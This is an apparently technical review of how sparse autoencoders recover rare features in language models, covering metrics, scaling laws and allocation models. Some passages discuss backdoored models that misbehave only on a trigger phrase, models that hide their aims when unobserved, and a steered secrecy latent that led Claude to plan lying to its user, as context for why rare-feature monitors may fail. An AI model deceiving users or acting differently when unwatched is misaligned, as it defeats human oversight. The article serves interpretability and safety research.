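# Sparse autoencoders and rare dangerous features: how recovery changes with frequency

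## What a sparse autoencoder learns, and what makes a feature rare

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the inner workings of a larger one. It takes the list of numbers that a language model computes for a piece of text and rewrites it as a sum of a few parts, chosen from thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each part will stand for something a person can recognise, such as a city, a turn of phrase or a bug in code. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

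If a model has an internal part for deceiving its user or designing a pathogen, an SAE might isolate that part, and safety researchers could then monitor it or switch it off. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported parts related to scam emails, power-seeking and biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. But an SAE learns from examples, and some of the things that worry safety researchers most may hardly ever appear in them.

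### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token, called an activation. An SAE trains on activations from one chosen place in the network.

A feature is a direction in activation space that the network uses to represent one concept. For example, the activation has a large component along one direction when the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, and along a different direction when it is about neuroscience. The whole activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the features active at that token. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat it as a useful approximation that holds in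 some settings, and they list counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces. So a feature sometimes has to be described by a small subspace instead of a single direction.

If all feature directions had to be at right angles, a model with 768 dimensions could hold at most 768 features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed how a network can exceed that limit. The number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a network can represent far more features than it has dimensions, but with some interference, meaning that one active feature makes others look slightly active too.

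In their smallest demonstration, a network compressed five features of varying importance into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a value of about 0.31 along its neighbour's direction. That error is tolerable if the two features are seldom active together and a later step sets small values to zero.

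Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It would explain why single neurons often respond to unrelated concepts, and it is the main reason for using an SAE instead of reading neurons one by one. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, since neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

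### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each entry of z is the value of one latent, a unit of the SAE. The decoder rebuilds the activation from these values:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction in activation space. Together these directions form the dictionary, and their number, N, is its width. The three SAEs of Templeton and colleagues had widths of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million. A feature is a property of the network, and a latent is an estimate of one, so the two may not match.

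Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the following quantity small, on average over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) grows as the SAE uses its latents more, and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Neither term measures whether a latent is meaningful. The method assumes that, if activations are sums of a few feature directions, learning those directions gives the lowest loss. This assumption can fail. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that an infinitely wide SAE with a single latent active at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly and still be of no interest.

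An SAE's training loss is averaged over tokens, so ignoring a feature that is active on one token in a million adds error on only one token in a million. Ignoring a feature that is active on every tenth token adds a hundred thousand times as much to the average loss, if the two features are equally strong when active.

Researchers have tried several versions of σ and S:

- ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the original design, set negative values to zero and penalise the sum of the latents' values, which has the side effect of shrinking all of them.
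- TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues scaled to 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4, have no penalty and keep only the k largest values for each token.
- BatchTopK SAEs, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the largest values over a whole batch of tokens, so that k holds only on average and some tokens use many more latents than others.
- JumpReLU SAEs, the subject of *Jumping Ahead* (2024), have a learned threshold for each latent, below which its value is zero, and penalise the number of active latents directly.
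- Matryoshka SAEs, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the reconstruction errors of nested dictionaries (the first few latents alone, then a larger set that includes them, and so on), which pushes general concepts into the early latents and specific ones into the later.

A wider dictionary does not simply add the concepts that a narrower one lacked, a problem that the Matryoshka design addresses and that also matters for rare features. A latent for punctuation may split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, because one specific latent can then replace a general one plus a correction. Alternatively, the general latent may remain but stop firing on some of the cases it should cover, which is known as feature absorption. In the Matryoshka paper's example, a latent for female names stops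 firing on "Lily" once "Lily" has its own latent. The same paper cites an earlier finding that, after the width was doubled, only about a third of the latents in the larger SAE represented anything new, so much of the added width went to subdividing concepts that the smaller SAE already had.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

The "sparse" in "sparse autoencoder" means that few latents are active at once. The usual measure is L0, the average number of nonzero entries in z. When the true features are known, one can also count how many of them are active at once.

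A feature is *rare* if it has a low firing frequency p, the share of tokens on which it is active. Each latent also has a firing frequency, and L0 is the sum of these frequencies across all latents. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 32, latents therefore fire on 0.2% of tokens on average. But one latent may fire on 40% of tokens and another on one in ten million. Removing the second would leave L0 unchanged to six decimal places, so a low L0 is not evidence that an SAE has learned rare features.

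People also call data sparse when a body of text has few examples of a topic. Concept frequency, which is how often the text mentions a concept, measures this kind of sparsity. Researchers use it as a rough stand-in for firing frequency when they do not know the true features. It is rough because a story can be about a betrayal for thirty pages without using the word, and each use of a word with two meanings counts toward both concepts.

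### Rare in which data?

A feature's frequency depends on the data in which it is measured. Three datasets matter here: the text used to train the language model, the text run through the model to produce activations for training the SAE, and the text people send the model once it is in use, which may resemble neither of the first two.

A model may not represent a feature that is rare in its training data, and no SAE, however wide, can recover a feature the model has left out. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained toy networks of the kind Elhage and colleagues had used, with 10,000 features of which about 50 were active at a time. Narrow networks gave some features a vector of almost zero length, effectively leaving them out, while networks above a critical width represented every feature. When the features differed in firing probability, the common ones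 were more likely to be represented, and the network had to be wider to represent them all. Two differences limit how far these results apply to language models. The toy network only had to reproduce its input, and the experimenters made every feature equally important, whereas a real model might keep a rare feature because getting it wrong would greatly increase its loss. A model that doesn't represent something is also presumably badly placed to act on it, so a feature that the model has learned and the SAE has not is more worrying.

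That case comes from the SAE's training data, and it is the easiest of the three to address because researchers can train the SAE on text in which the concept is common. They cannot easily change the data that an existing large model was trained on.

The two kinds of rarity are hard to tell apart in practice. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept was in text, the wider the SAE had to be to have a latent for it. But their SAE data closely resembled Claude's training text, so they could not say whether the concept's frequency in the SAE data or in Claude's training text was responsible.

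When a dangerous feature is rare in deployment, even an accurate latent can also produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a latent never misses the feature but fires wrongly on one message in 10,000. If the feature is present in one message in a million, reviewers will check about a hundred false alarms for each real one.

A feature can be rare in one of these places and common in another. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs without any text in the dialogue format people use to talk to Claude, so anything specific to that format was missing from the SAEs' training data but always present in use. They still found latents for chatbots and for conversation in general that respond to such dialogues, which the SAEs had evidently learned from interviews, scripts and similar text. This is encouraging, but these are broad concepts, and ordinary writing contains similar ones. It would be less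 surprising if an SAE missed something Claude learned only in its later training as an assistant.

### Why dangerous features might be rare, and why some are not

Some dangerous features are rare because little text covers their subject. General discussion of biological weapons is common, but practical detail about making one fills a tiny share of the web. Other features would be rare because they are tied to behaviour that appears only in unusual situations. For example, a model with a planted backdoor might misbehave only when it reads a certain phrase, and another model might hide its aims except when it has reason to think nobody is checking. Ordinary web text contains neither the phrase nor the situation, so an SAE could train on billions of tokens of it without the relevant feature activating once.

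However, many concepts that safety researchers look for are common. Templeton and colleagues remark that a model's training data will contain countless stories about betrayal, flatterers and killer robots. Their latent for treacherous turns is broad enough to activate even on a complaint about websites that bring in advertising once they dominate the market, so it has many chances to fire.

Whether this is reassuring depends on what the latent represents. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. If a model uses the same direction when it deceives someone as when it reads about deception, the common feature is the one to monitor, and rarity is much less of a problem. If it uses a separate direction for its own deception, that direction could be extremely rare, and the common one would be a poor guide to it. There is some evidence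 for a shared direction. When the researchers set a latent for secrecy to five times its observed maximum, Claude planned to lie to its user. This shows that the direction can cause the behaviour, but not that it is active whenever the behaviour arises without intervention, which a monitor would need.

### Measuring recovery

Recovery is the match between what an SAE has learned and the true features. It can be a match of direction (does the latent point the right way?) or of detection (does it fire at the right times?). Explained variance, the figure that papers most often report, measures neither. It is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs:

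explained variance = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (total variance of the activations)

To compare directions, researchers often use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) computes it on artificial data with known features. The benchmark takes the absolute cosine similarity between every latent's decoder direction and every true feature's direction, where 1 means the same line and 0 means a right angle. It then pairs latents with features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and averages the similarity over the pairs. Other papers apply the same method to the latents' activation values instead of their directions, and the two versions can give different results.

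The usual measure of detection is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the latent's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects). Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens and a latent fires on 1,200 tokens, 900 of them correctly. Then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and F1 is about 0.82. Accuracy would be useless for rare features, because if a feature is present on one token in a thousand, a latent that never fires is right 99.9% of the time.

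Some latents, called dead latents, never fire. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, and about 65% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead. Gao and colleagues used the same cutoff and found up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, and 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE with countermeasures. Dead latents are mostly wasted capacity. But a latent that had perfectly learned a feature occurring once in 100 million tokens would have about a 90% chance of not firing in such a sample, so the test cannot distinguish a failed latent from one that has learned a very rare feature.

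Suppose there are five true features at right angles to one another, each firing independently and at strength 1 whenever it fires, and an SAE with only four latents learns the four most common ones perfectly. A feature that fires with frequency p contributes p(1 − p) to the variance.

| Feature | Firing frequency | Variance contributed | Has a latent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.2400 | yes |
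| B | 20% | 0.1600 | yes |
| C | 10% | 0.0900 | yes |
| D | 5% | 0.0475 | yes |
| E | 0.1% | 0.0010 | no |

The SAE misses E, which contributes 0.0010 of a total variance of about 0.5385, so explained variance is 99.8%. Had it missed A instead, explained variance would have been 55%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute the MCC by dividing by the number of latents or the number of features, whichever is smaller, so here it averages over four perfect pairs and equals 1.0. F1, averaged over the latents, is also 1.0, and no latent is dead. If E is the dangerous feature, this SAE is useless for finding it despite nearly perfect scores. Averaging the MCC over all five features would lower it to 0.8, but with one feature missing out of 10,000, it would be 0.9999.

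How strongly a feature fires also matters, so a rare, strong feature can be more worth learning than a more common, weak one. In the example, if E fired at strength 10, its contribution to the variance would rise a hundredfold, to about 0.1, and the SAE would do better to learn E and drop D.

Explained variance can mislead even when no single feature is at issue. On their artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the Matching Pursuit SAE, which picks its latents one after another, had the best explained variance of the designs they compared but poor MCC and F1. To learn anything about rare features, researchers have to score each true feature separately and sort the scores by frequency. They can do this with artificial data, but nobody has the list of true features for a language model, so there they have to use concepts they can name and count in text instead.

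## Claude 3 Sonnet: which concepts get a latent of their own

The rule that rarer features need wider dictionaries comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton and colleagues checked how completely their SAEs covered the concepts Claude 3 Sonnet represents. They had no list of the model's features, so they looked for a latent for each item on lists of ordinary things, such as cities and chemical elements.

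Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, and could name tens of individual streets in many of them. Yet *Scaling Monosemanticity* found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in its largest SAE. Gaps in the model's knowledge can't explain why latents for the other 40% weren't found.

### How the researchers judged a match

Scaling Monosemanticity gave Claude a short prompt containing the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents with the highest values on the last token. Claude described what each one responds to, and a human rater decided whether the concept was the most important part of any description. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists, *especially* Feynman, would just about pass, but one for mid-20th-century physicists *such as* Feynman would fail.

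This is a reasonable way to check hundreds of concepts, but it can go wrong in both directions. A concept fails if its latent ranks sixth on the prompt. A latent can also pass with low recall, missing most mentions of its concept, because the rater sees a description instead of a record of every time the concept came up.

Recall is hard to measure for rare concepts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), a set of informal research notes, describes an attempt to measure it for four of the latents in the original paper. The researchers had a newer Claude model read 160,000 snippets of text, about 20 million tokens, and pick out the ones relevant to each concept. They did not find enough relevant text for the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge is well known, so the same procedure would need far more text for a truly rare concept.

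### The frequency threshold

To find out why some concepts had latents and others didn't, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single-word names that have few other common meanings and vary widely in how often people write them. They then counted each name in a body of text similar to the SAEs' training data.

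Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a latent, and elements that it mentioned rarely or never did not. The larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts, and the cutoff was roughly the same in all four categories. The researchers defined the threshold as the frequency at which a concept becomes more than 50% likely to have a latent. In all three SAEs it was slightly below

1 / (number of alive latents)

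In the larger SAEs this number is much smaller than the width, because so many latents were dead.

| Width | Dead latents | Alive latents | 1 / (alive latents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | one token in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | one token in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | one token in 12 million |

From the smallest SAE to the largest, the width grew 32-fold but the number of alive latents grew only about 11-fold, and the threshold changed with the number of alive latents, not with the width. When the researchers rescaled each SAE's frequencies by its number of alive latents, the three curves nearly coincided in a single S-shape. This shape means the transition is gradual, so some concepts rarer than the threshold have latents and some more common ones lack them.

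A concept at the threshold occurs much less often than a typical latent fires. Fewer than 300 of the 12 million alive latents were active on an average token, so the average latent fires on at most one token in 40,000. That is up to 300 times the frequency of a concept at the threshold.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule is connected to Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common item in a collection is about 1/i as common as the first. If an SAE had one latent for each of the N most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency proportional to 1/N, which fits the measurements. But real SAEs also use several latents for a single common concept, and a proper theory has to account for that.

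### One token in a billion

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with about a billion alive latents, roughly 80 times as many as the largest of the three had. The total width would have to be larger, because some latents would be dead. It would be almost 3 billion if 65% were dead again, and a little under 1.1 billion with the 7% that Gao and colleagues achieved in their largest SAE.

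The SAE would also need more data. Templeton and colleagues reason that if a feature must appear some fixed number of times for an SAE to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. They don't give that number, but the SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 allows a rough guess. It had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens, or about 2,500 tokens per latent. At that ratio, a billion latents would need 2.5 trillion tokens, and a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about 2,500 times.

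This might be too pessimistic. When Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on GPT-4 until they stopped improving, the number of tokens needed grew only as about N^0.65, where N is the number of latents. Scaling up from the same 40 billion tokens with that exponent gives around 600 billion tokens for a billion latents. But they point out that the trend must eventually break, because each token activates only k latents in a TopK SAE. If the data grows more slowly than the width, the average latent has fewer tokens to learn from. With an exponent of 0.65, that number falls by more than half with each tenfold increase in width.

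Training compute grows in proportion to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. If both have to grow 80-fold, compute grows about 6,400-fold.

These figures extrapolate the rule far beyond the data. It is based on three SAEs, all trained on one layer of one model, whose numbers of alive latents varied by a factor of 11. A billion alive latents is a further factor of 80 beyond that range. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the measurement on a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the threshold would be as close to 1 / (alive latents) in a newer model or with a newer SAE design. It is much safer to conclude that wider SAEs reach rarer concepts than to predict the width needed for a particular concept.

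### Problems with the rule

Counting words is a crude way to measure how often a feature fires. The researchers searched for each name with a space on either side, which counts the verb "lead" as the metal, as they acknowledge. It also misses "zinc" when a comma or full stop follows. A latent for a place can also fire on a description that never names the place, as their latents for countries do. The true firing frequency of these features could easily be several times the count. This error would affect all three SAEs about equally, so the threshold would still fall as the SAE grows, but the close match with 1 / (alive latents) may be partly luck.

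The number of alive latents is also uncertain, because very rare latents can look dead in the test. In the largest SAE, a latent that fired on one token in 12 million had about a 43% chance of being counted as dead. The chance is smaller if a latent fires more often than its concept's name appears. In an SAE with a billion latents, nearly all of the latents at the threshold would look dead unless the sample contained billions of tokens.

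Because the SAEs' training text is similar to Claude's, it is hard to tell in which of the two a concept's rarity matters. Comparing the SAEs answers part of this question. All three were trained on the same layer of the same model, so if a concept has a latent in the largest SAE but not in the smallest, Claude represents the concept and the smallest SAE missed it. It remains unclear why SAEs miss rare concepts in particular. The SAE's training data may contain too few examples. Or Claude, having been trained on few examples itself, may represent rare concepts more weakly, so that learning them reduces the SAE's loss less. Training the SAE on text full of the concept should solve the first problem but would help less with the second.

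The concepts were also easy to count, because elements and vegetables have names that a computer can search for. A model's intention to mislead its user has no such name, so nobody can count how often it occurs by searching for a string. A feature for that intention could also fire much more strongly or weakly than the feature for zinc. The study found latents for several concepts related to safety, but it did not measure a frequency threshold for them, so applying the rule to deception or sabotage is a guess.

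A concept without its own latent may still be present in the SAE's output. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be specified by combining a latent for large cities that aren't capitals with a latent for places in New York State. Some of the missing London boroughs could be represented in the same way. The researchers took the missing boroughs as a sign that Claude contains many more features than they had found, and that larger SAEs might extract them. But Claude may instead have no single direction for some boroughs and build them out of more general features, in which case no SAE would find one, however wide it was.

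For safety work, a single latent is more useful than a combination, because someone browsing an SAE might find a latent for planting backdoors without thinking to look for it. They would need to know which latents to look at together to spot the same concept in a combination of five ordinary ones.

### Dark matter

Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, estimated how much is missing in a note in the July 2024 *Circuits Updates*. He gave the largest SAE's size as 13 million features, where the paper had said about 12 million. He wrote that this SAE has latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knows about small coffee shops there and which streets cross. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, then Claude has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, and the missing ones are correspondingly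 rarer. That would be at least 1.3 billion features, so by the threshold rule an SAE that caught them would be about as large as the one for a once-in-a-billion concept.

Olah also raises the possibility of features for memorised text, each firing only on one particular passage. There could be a huge number of these, each extremely rare. He calls such features a kind of dark matter, because they might be the vast majority of all features and still be practically invisible. He compares an SAE to a telescope that picks out the brightest stars first, with better telescopes picking out fainter ones. Without a breakthrough in efficiency, features below some frequency may never be recoverable.

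The argument is weakest where it infers features from knowledge. Claude's knowledge of a coffee shop shows that the information is stored somewhere in the network, but not that the shop has its own direction in the middle layer, for the same reason that the missing boroughs might not. Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, so the factor of a hundred is best read as a tentative estimate.

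Olah remarks in passing that these features are less important because they are uncommon. That is fair if the aim is to explain most of what a model does, but frequency is a poor measure of importance for safety, where one rare behaviour can matter more than all of the model's usual behaviour.

### The cost of finding every feature

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude contains. They wrote that finding all of them in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had taken. They concluded that the field needs far more efficient algorithms, and suggested reducing the computation SAEs need, for example by using only part of the SAE on each token, or changing the training so that an SAE can learn a rare feature from fewer examples.

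A model can't have an unlimited number of features, because it has to compute them with a limited number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of problems, a network needs at least on the order of m log m parameters to compute m features. Representing m features is much less demanding and can take as few as about log m neurons, but a model has to compute a feature before it can represent it, unless it can read the feature directly off its input.

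Adler and Shavit's bound is too loose to refute the claim about compute. Ignoring constant factors, it would allow a few billion features in a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10,000-dimensional activations. Each SAE latent for that model would have 10,000 encoder weights and 10,000 decoder weights, so an SAE with only 5 million latents would have as many parameters as the model, and one with 3 billion latents would have 600 times as many. Training the larger SAE would take more compute than training the model did, unless it needed less than about a six-hundredth of the tokens.

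The objection would be much stronger if every feature required about as many parameters as the model's activations have dimensions. Then the hypothetical model could have only about 10 million features, and an SAE for all of them would be just twice the model's size. But Adler and Shavit also describe networks that compute simple logical combinations of their inputs with only about (log m)² parameters per feature, so networks don't always need that many. Nobody knows whether language models come anywhere near that efficiency. It is therefore plausible that finding every feature would take more compute than training the model, and the main uncertainty is the unknown number of features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, still describes the features of a trained network as usually unknown.

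### Reconstruction scaling laws

Researchers can measure with precision how an SAE's reconstruction error falls as it grows. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted this formula, where N is the width, k is the number of latents active at once, and L is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the activations:

L(N, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log N − 0.042 log k log N) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

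With k = 32 it simplifies to about

L = 1.49 × N^(−0.16) + 0.20

Doubling the width removes about 11% of the first term. The second term doesn't depend on width, so according to the formula even a very wide SAE with 32 active latents would leave a fifth of the variance unexplained. The researchers had not expected this floor, and suggest that the activations may contain noise or structure that an SAE can't capture. A long tail of features too rare to be learned at any width they tried might look much like a floor too.

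They fitted a second law for the best error at a given computing budget:

L = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

C is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. At C = 1 the formula gives about 0.15, so an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still miss about 15% of the variance, if the trend continued far beyond the amounts of compute they tested. They also found that larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error.

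A single rare feature barely affects average error, so the smoothness of these curves doesn't show that features are recovered steadily from common to rare. Missing ten thousand features that are each active on one token in a billion would add only about 0.00001 to L, even if each made up all of the variance on its token, while doubling the width from 131,072 to 262,144 lowers L by about 0.02. A billion such features together could matter a great deal, so the curves may well reflect rare features as a whole, but they would look the same with or without the one feature that a safety researcher wanted.

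An SAE can also lower its error without learning anything rare. The smallest of the three SAEs on Claude had one latent for San Francisco. The middle one had two latents in its place, and the largest had eleven, each more specific. Some of the added width went to new concepts. The two larger SAEs had a group of latents for earthquakes, and Templeton and colleagues found nothing related among the nearest latents in the smallest. We can't tell from the loss how much of the added width goes to new concepts and how much to splitting existing ones.

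SAEs with the same width and training data can still learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that were trained on a small open model, Pythia-160M, and differed only in their random starting values. Some latents appeared in only one of the SAEs, and the share that the SAEs had in common fell as they got wider. Training for longer made the SAEs more similar.

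Scores other than reconstruction error have similar problems. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their largest SAE's reconstructions, the model scored 98.2% on a common measure of how well it still predicted text. But by another measure, it was about as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

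To check for particular features, Gao and colleagues put together 61 classification tasks, such as recognising a text's sentiment or language, and looked for the single latent that did best on each. Wider SAEs generally did better. But sentiment and language are present in practically every text an SAE trains on, so good results on these tasks are little evidence that an SAE would recover a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

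## A mathematical model of how latents are divided between common and rare features

A wider SAE splits common concepts more finely and also reaches rarer ones. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out how the latents would divide between these two uses if training always found the lowest possible loss. In their model, the SAE has a fixed number of latents, and each one goes where it lowers the loss most. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) had used the same mathematics to describe how a whole neural network divides its capacity among the patterns in its data.

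In the best case, N latents recover the N most common features. In the worst case, a few common features take up nearly all the latents, and their share keeps growing as the SAE gets wider.

### From the training loss to a budget

The model treats activations as sums of features, with feature i active on a share p_i of tokens. Each feature has its own subspace of one or more dimensions. Michaud and colleagues assume that every latent belongs to a single feature, meaning that it fires only when that feature is active and its direction lies within that feature's subspace. They also assume that the subspaces of different features are orthogonal.

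By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared error on a token is then the sum of the squared errors on the features active there. The sparsity penalty adds up in the same way, because no latent serves two features. The average loss becomes

loss = Σ p_i L_i(n_i), with Σ n_i = N

Here n_i is the number of latents assigned to feature i, and L_i(n_i) is the lowest average loss that n_i latents can reach on that feature when it is active. In this model, training an SAE amounts to choosing each n_i.

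### One latent per feature

The simplest features are discrete, meaning that they have the same direction and strength whenever they are active. If we set that strength to 1, a feature without a latent adds a loss of 1 each time it is active. With one latent, the SAE reconstructs the feature perfectly, and the only remaining loss is the sparsity penalty λ. A second latent does not reduce the loss further.

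Giving feature i a latent therefore lowers the average loss by p_i(1 − λ), and the best use of N latents is one for each of the N most common features. To get a scaling law out of this, Michaud and colleagues assume that frequency falls as a power of rank:

p_i ∝ i^(−s)

A larger tail exponent s means that features get rare more quickly. The loss that more latents could still remove is proportional to the total frequency of the features ranked below N, which for s above 1 is about

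Σ_{i>N} i^(−s) ≈ N^(−(s−1)) / (s − 1)

So the loss falls as N^(−(s−1)), a power law like the ones that researchers have fitted to real SAEs.

If s = 1.5, a feature 1,000 times rarer than another is 1,000^(1/1.5) = 100 times further down the ranking, so an SAE needs 100 times as many latents to reach it. If s were 1, as in Zipf's law, it would need 1,000 times as many.

### Features spread over a curve

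Some concepts do not fit a single direction. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. A feature whose values trace out a curve or surface within its subspace is called a feature manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found feature manifolds for ages, temperatures, colours and days in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When they moved an activation smoothly from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's predictions also changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

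An SAE can reconstruct any point on a circle with four latents, one for each direction along two axes, but more latents can still lower its loss. With an L1 penalty, a point halfway between two latents at right angles needs a value of 0.71 on each, 1.41 in total, while a latent pointing straight at it needs only 1. The penalty therefore falls as more latents are spread around the circle, each firing on a shorter arc, which researchers call tiling. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle, the loss levelled off only once the SAEs had dozens of latents.

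To include tiling in the model, they let the loss on each feature fall gradually:

L(n) = n^(−b)

With a small loss exponent b, each extra latent helps only a little, but the help goes on for a long time.

At the best allocation, one more latent must lower the total loss by the same amount whichever feature it goes to. Otherwise the SAE could improve by moving a latent from one feature to another. One more latent on feature i lowers the loss by about b p_i n_i^(−(1+b)). Setting this equal to the same constant for every feature gives

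n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+b))

Since p_i falls as i^(−s), n_i falls as i^(−γ), where γ = s/(1 + b). Going down the ranking, each feature gets fewer latents, until at some rank D a feature gets just one. Rarer features get none, so D is also the number of features found. The budget becomes

N = D^γ × Σ_{i=1}^{D} i^(−γ)

If b is greater than s − 1, then γ is below 1 and the sum grows as D^(1−γ). The powers of D combine to give D ≈ (1 − γ)N, so the number of features found grows in proportion to the width, and the loss falls as N^(−(s−1)), as it did for discrete features.

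If b is less than s − 1, then γ is above 1, and the sum approaches a fixed number however large D gets. Then N grows as D^γ, which means that

D ∝ N^((1+b)/s)

and the loss falls as N^(−b). The exponent (1+b)/s is below 1, so as the SAE grows, a shrinking share of its latents finds anything new. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological. On the boundary between the two regimes, D is roughly N divided by its logarithm.

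With s = 1.5, the boundary is at b = 0.5:

| Loss on each feature | Number of features found | Latents needed for a feature 1,000 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | N | 100 times as many |
| b = 1 | about N/4 | 100 times as many |
| b = 0.25 | grows as N^0.83 | about 250 times as many |
| b = 0.05 | grows as N^0.70 | about 720 times as many |

The last column compares one SAE with another and leaves out constant factors, which can be large. With b = 0.25, the formula predicts that it takes about 84 million latents to reach the millionth feature, and that nearly 16 million of them go to the most common feature. With discrete features, a million latents would be enough.

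Brill checked the allocation formula on simulated data by trying 2,000 random ways of dividing 500 units of capacity, and the best divisions were close to the prediction. This supports the algebra, but it doesn't show that an SAE trained normally would find the same division, because Brill set each allocation directly.

A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents and s = 1.5, in which the most common feature had a gradual loss curve and all the others were discrete. When b was far below 0.5, the SAE found only about 3 million features, and the remaining 97 million or so latents tiled that one feature's manifold.

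For example, when b = 0.1, the 97-millionth latent on the manifold lowers the loss only slightly, but about as much as the first latent on a feature 6 billion times rarer than the manifold would. With s = 1.5, that feature's frequency rank is over 3 million. The rarest feature the SAE finds is then nearly 200 times more common than the rarest it would have found without the manifold.

### When tiling stops early

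The value of b depends on the shape of the manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. For spheres with six to eight dimensions, they measured a b of about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. If common features were like these spheres, any s above 1.05 would put an SAE in the pathological regime.

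But real features vary in strength, so Michaud and colleagues also let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2. The loss then levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. JumpReLU SAEs gave the same result. In the model, an early plateau acts like a very large b and leaves the remaining latents free for rarer features. They think this is probably the strongest argument against the pathological regime, since earlier work had found such variation in real models.

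A likely explanation is that a ReLU latent fires when the activation's component along its direction exceeds a threshold, so it can't fire only on a short arc when the radius varies. For example, a latent with a threshold of 0.9 fires on points within 26 degrees of its direction on a circle of radius 1 and within 63 degrees at radius 2, but it never fires at radius 0.5.

If this explanation is right, the result might not hold for TopK SAEs, which choose latents by comparing their values with one another. Doubling the length of the activation barely changes which values are largest. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on 150 synthetic manifolds. On the curved manifolds, reconstruction improved with width between 256 and 4,096 latents, at a rate that depended mainly on the manifold's number of dimensions. This is not a direct test, because they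 varied dimension and curvature but not the distance from a centre.

### Features that are large when they fire

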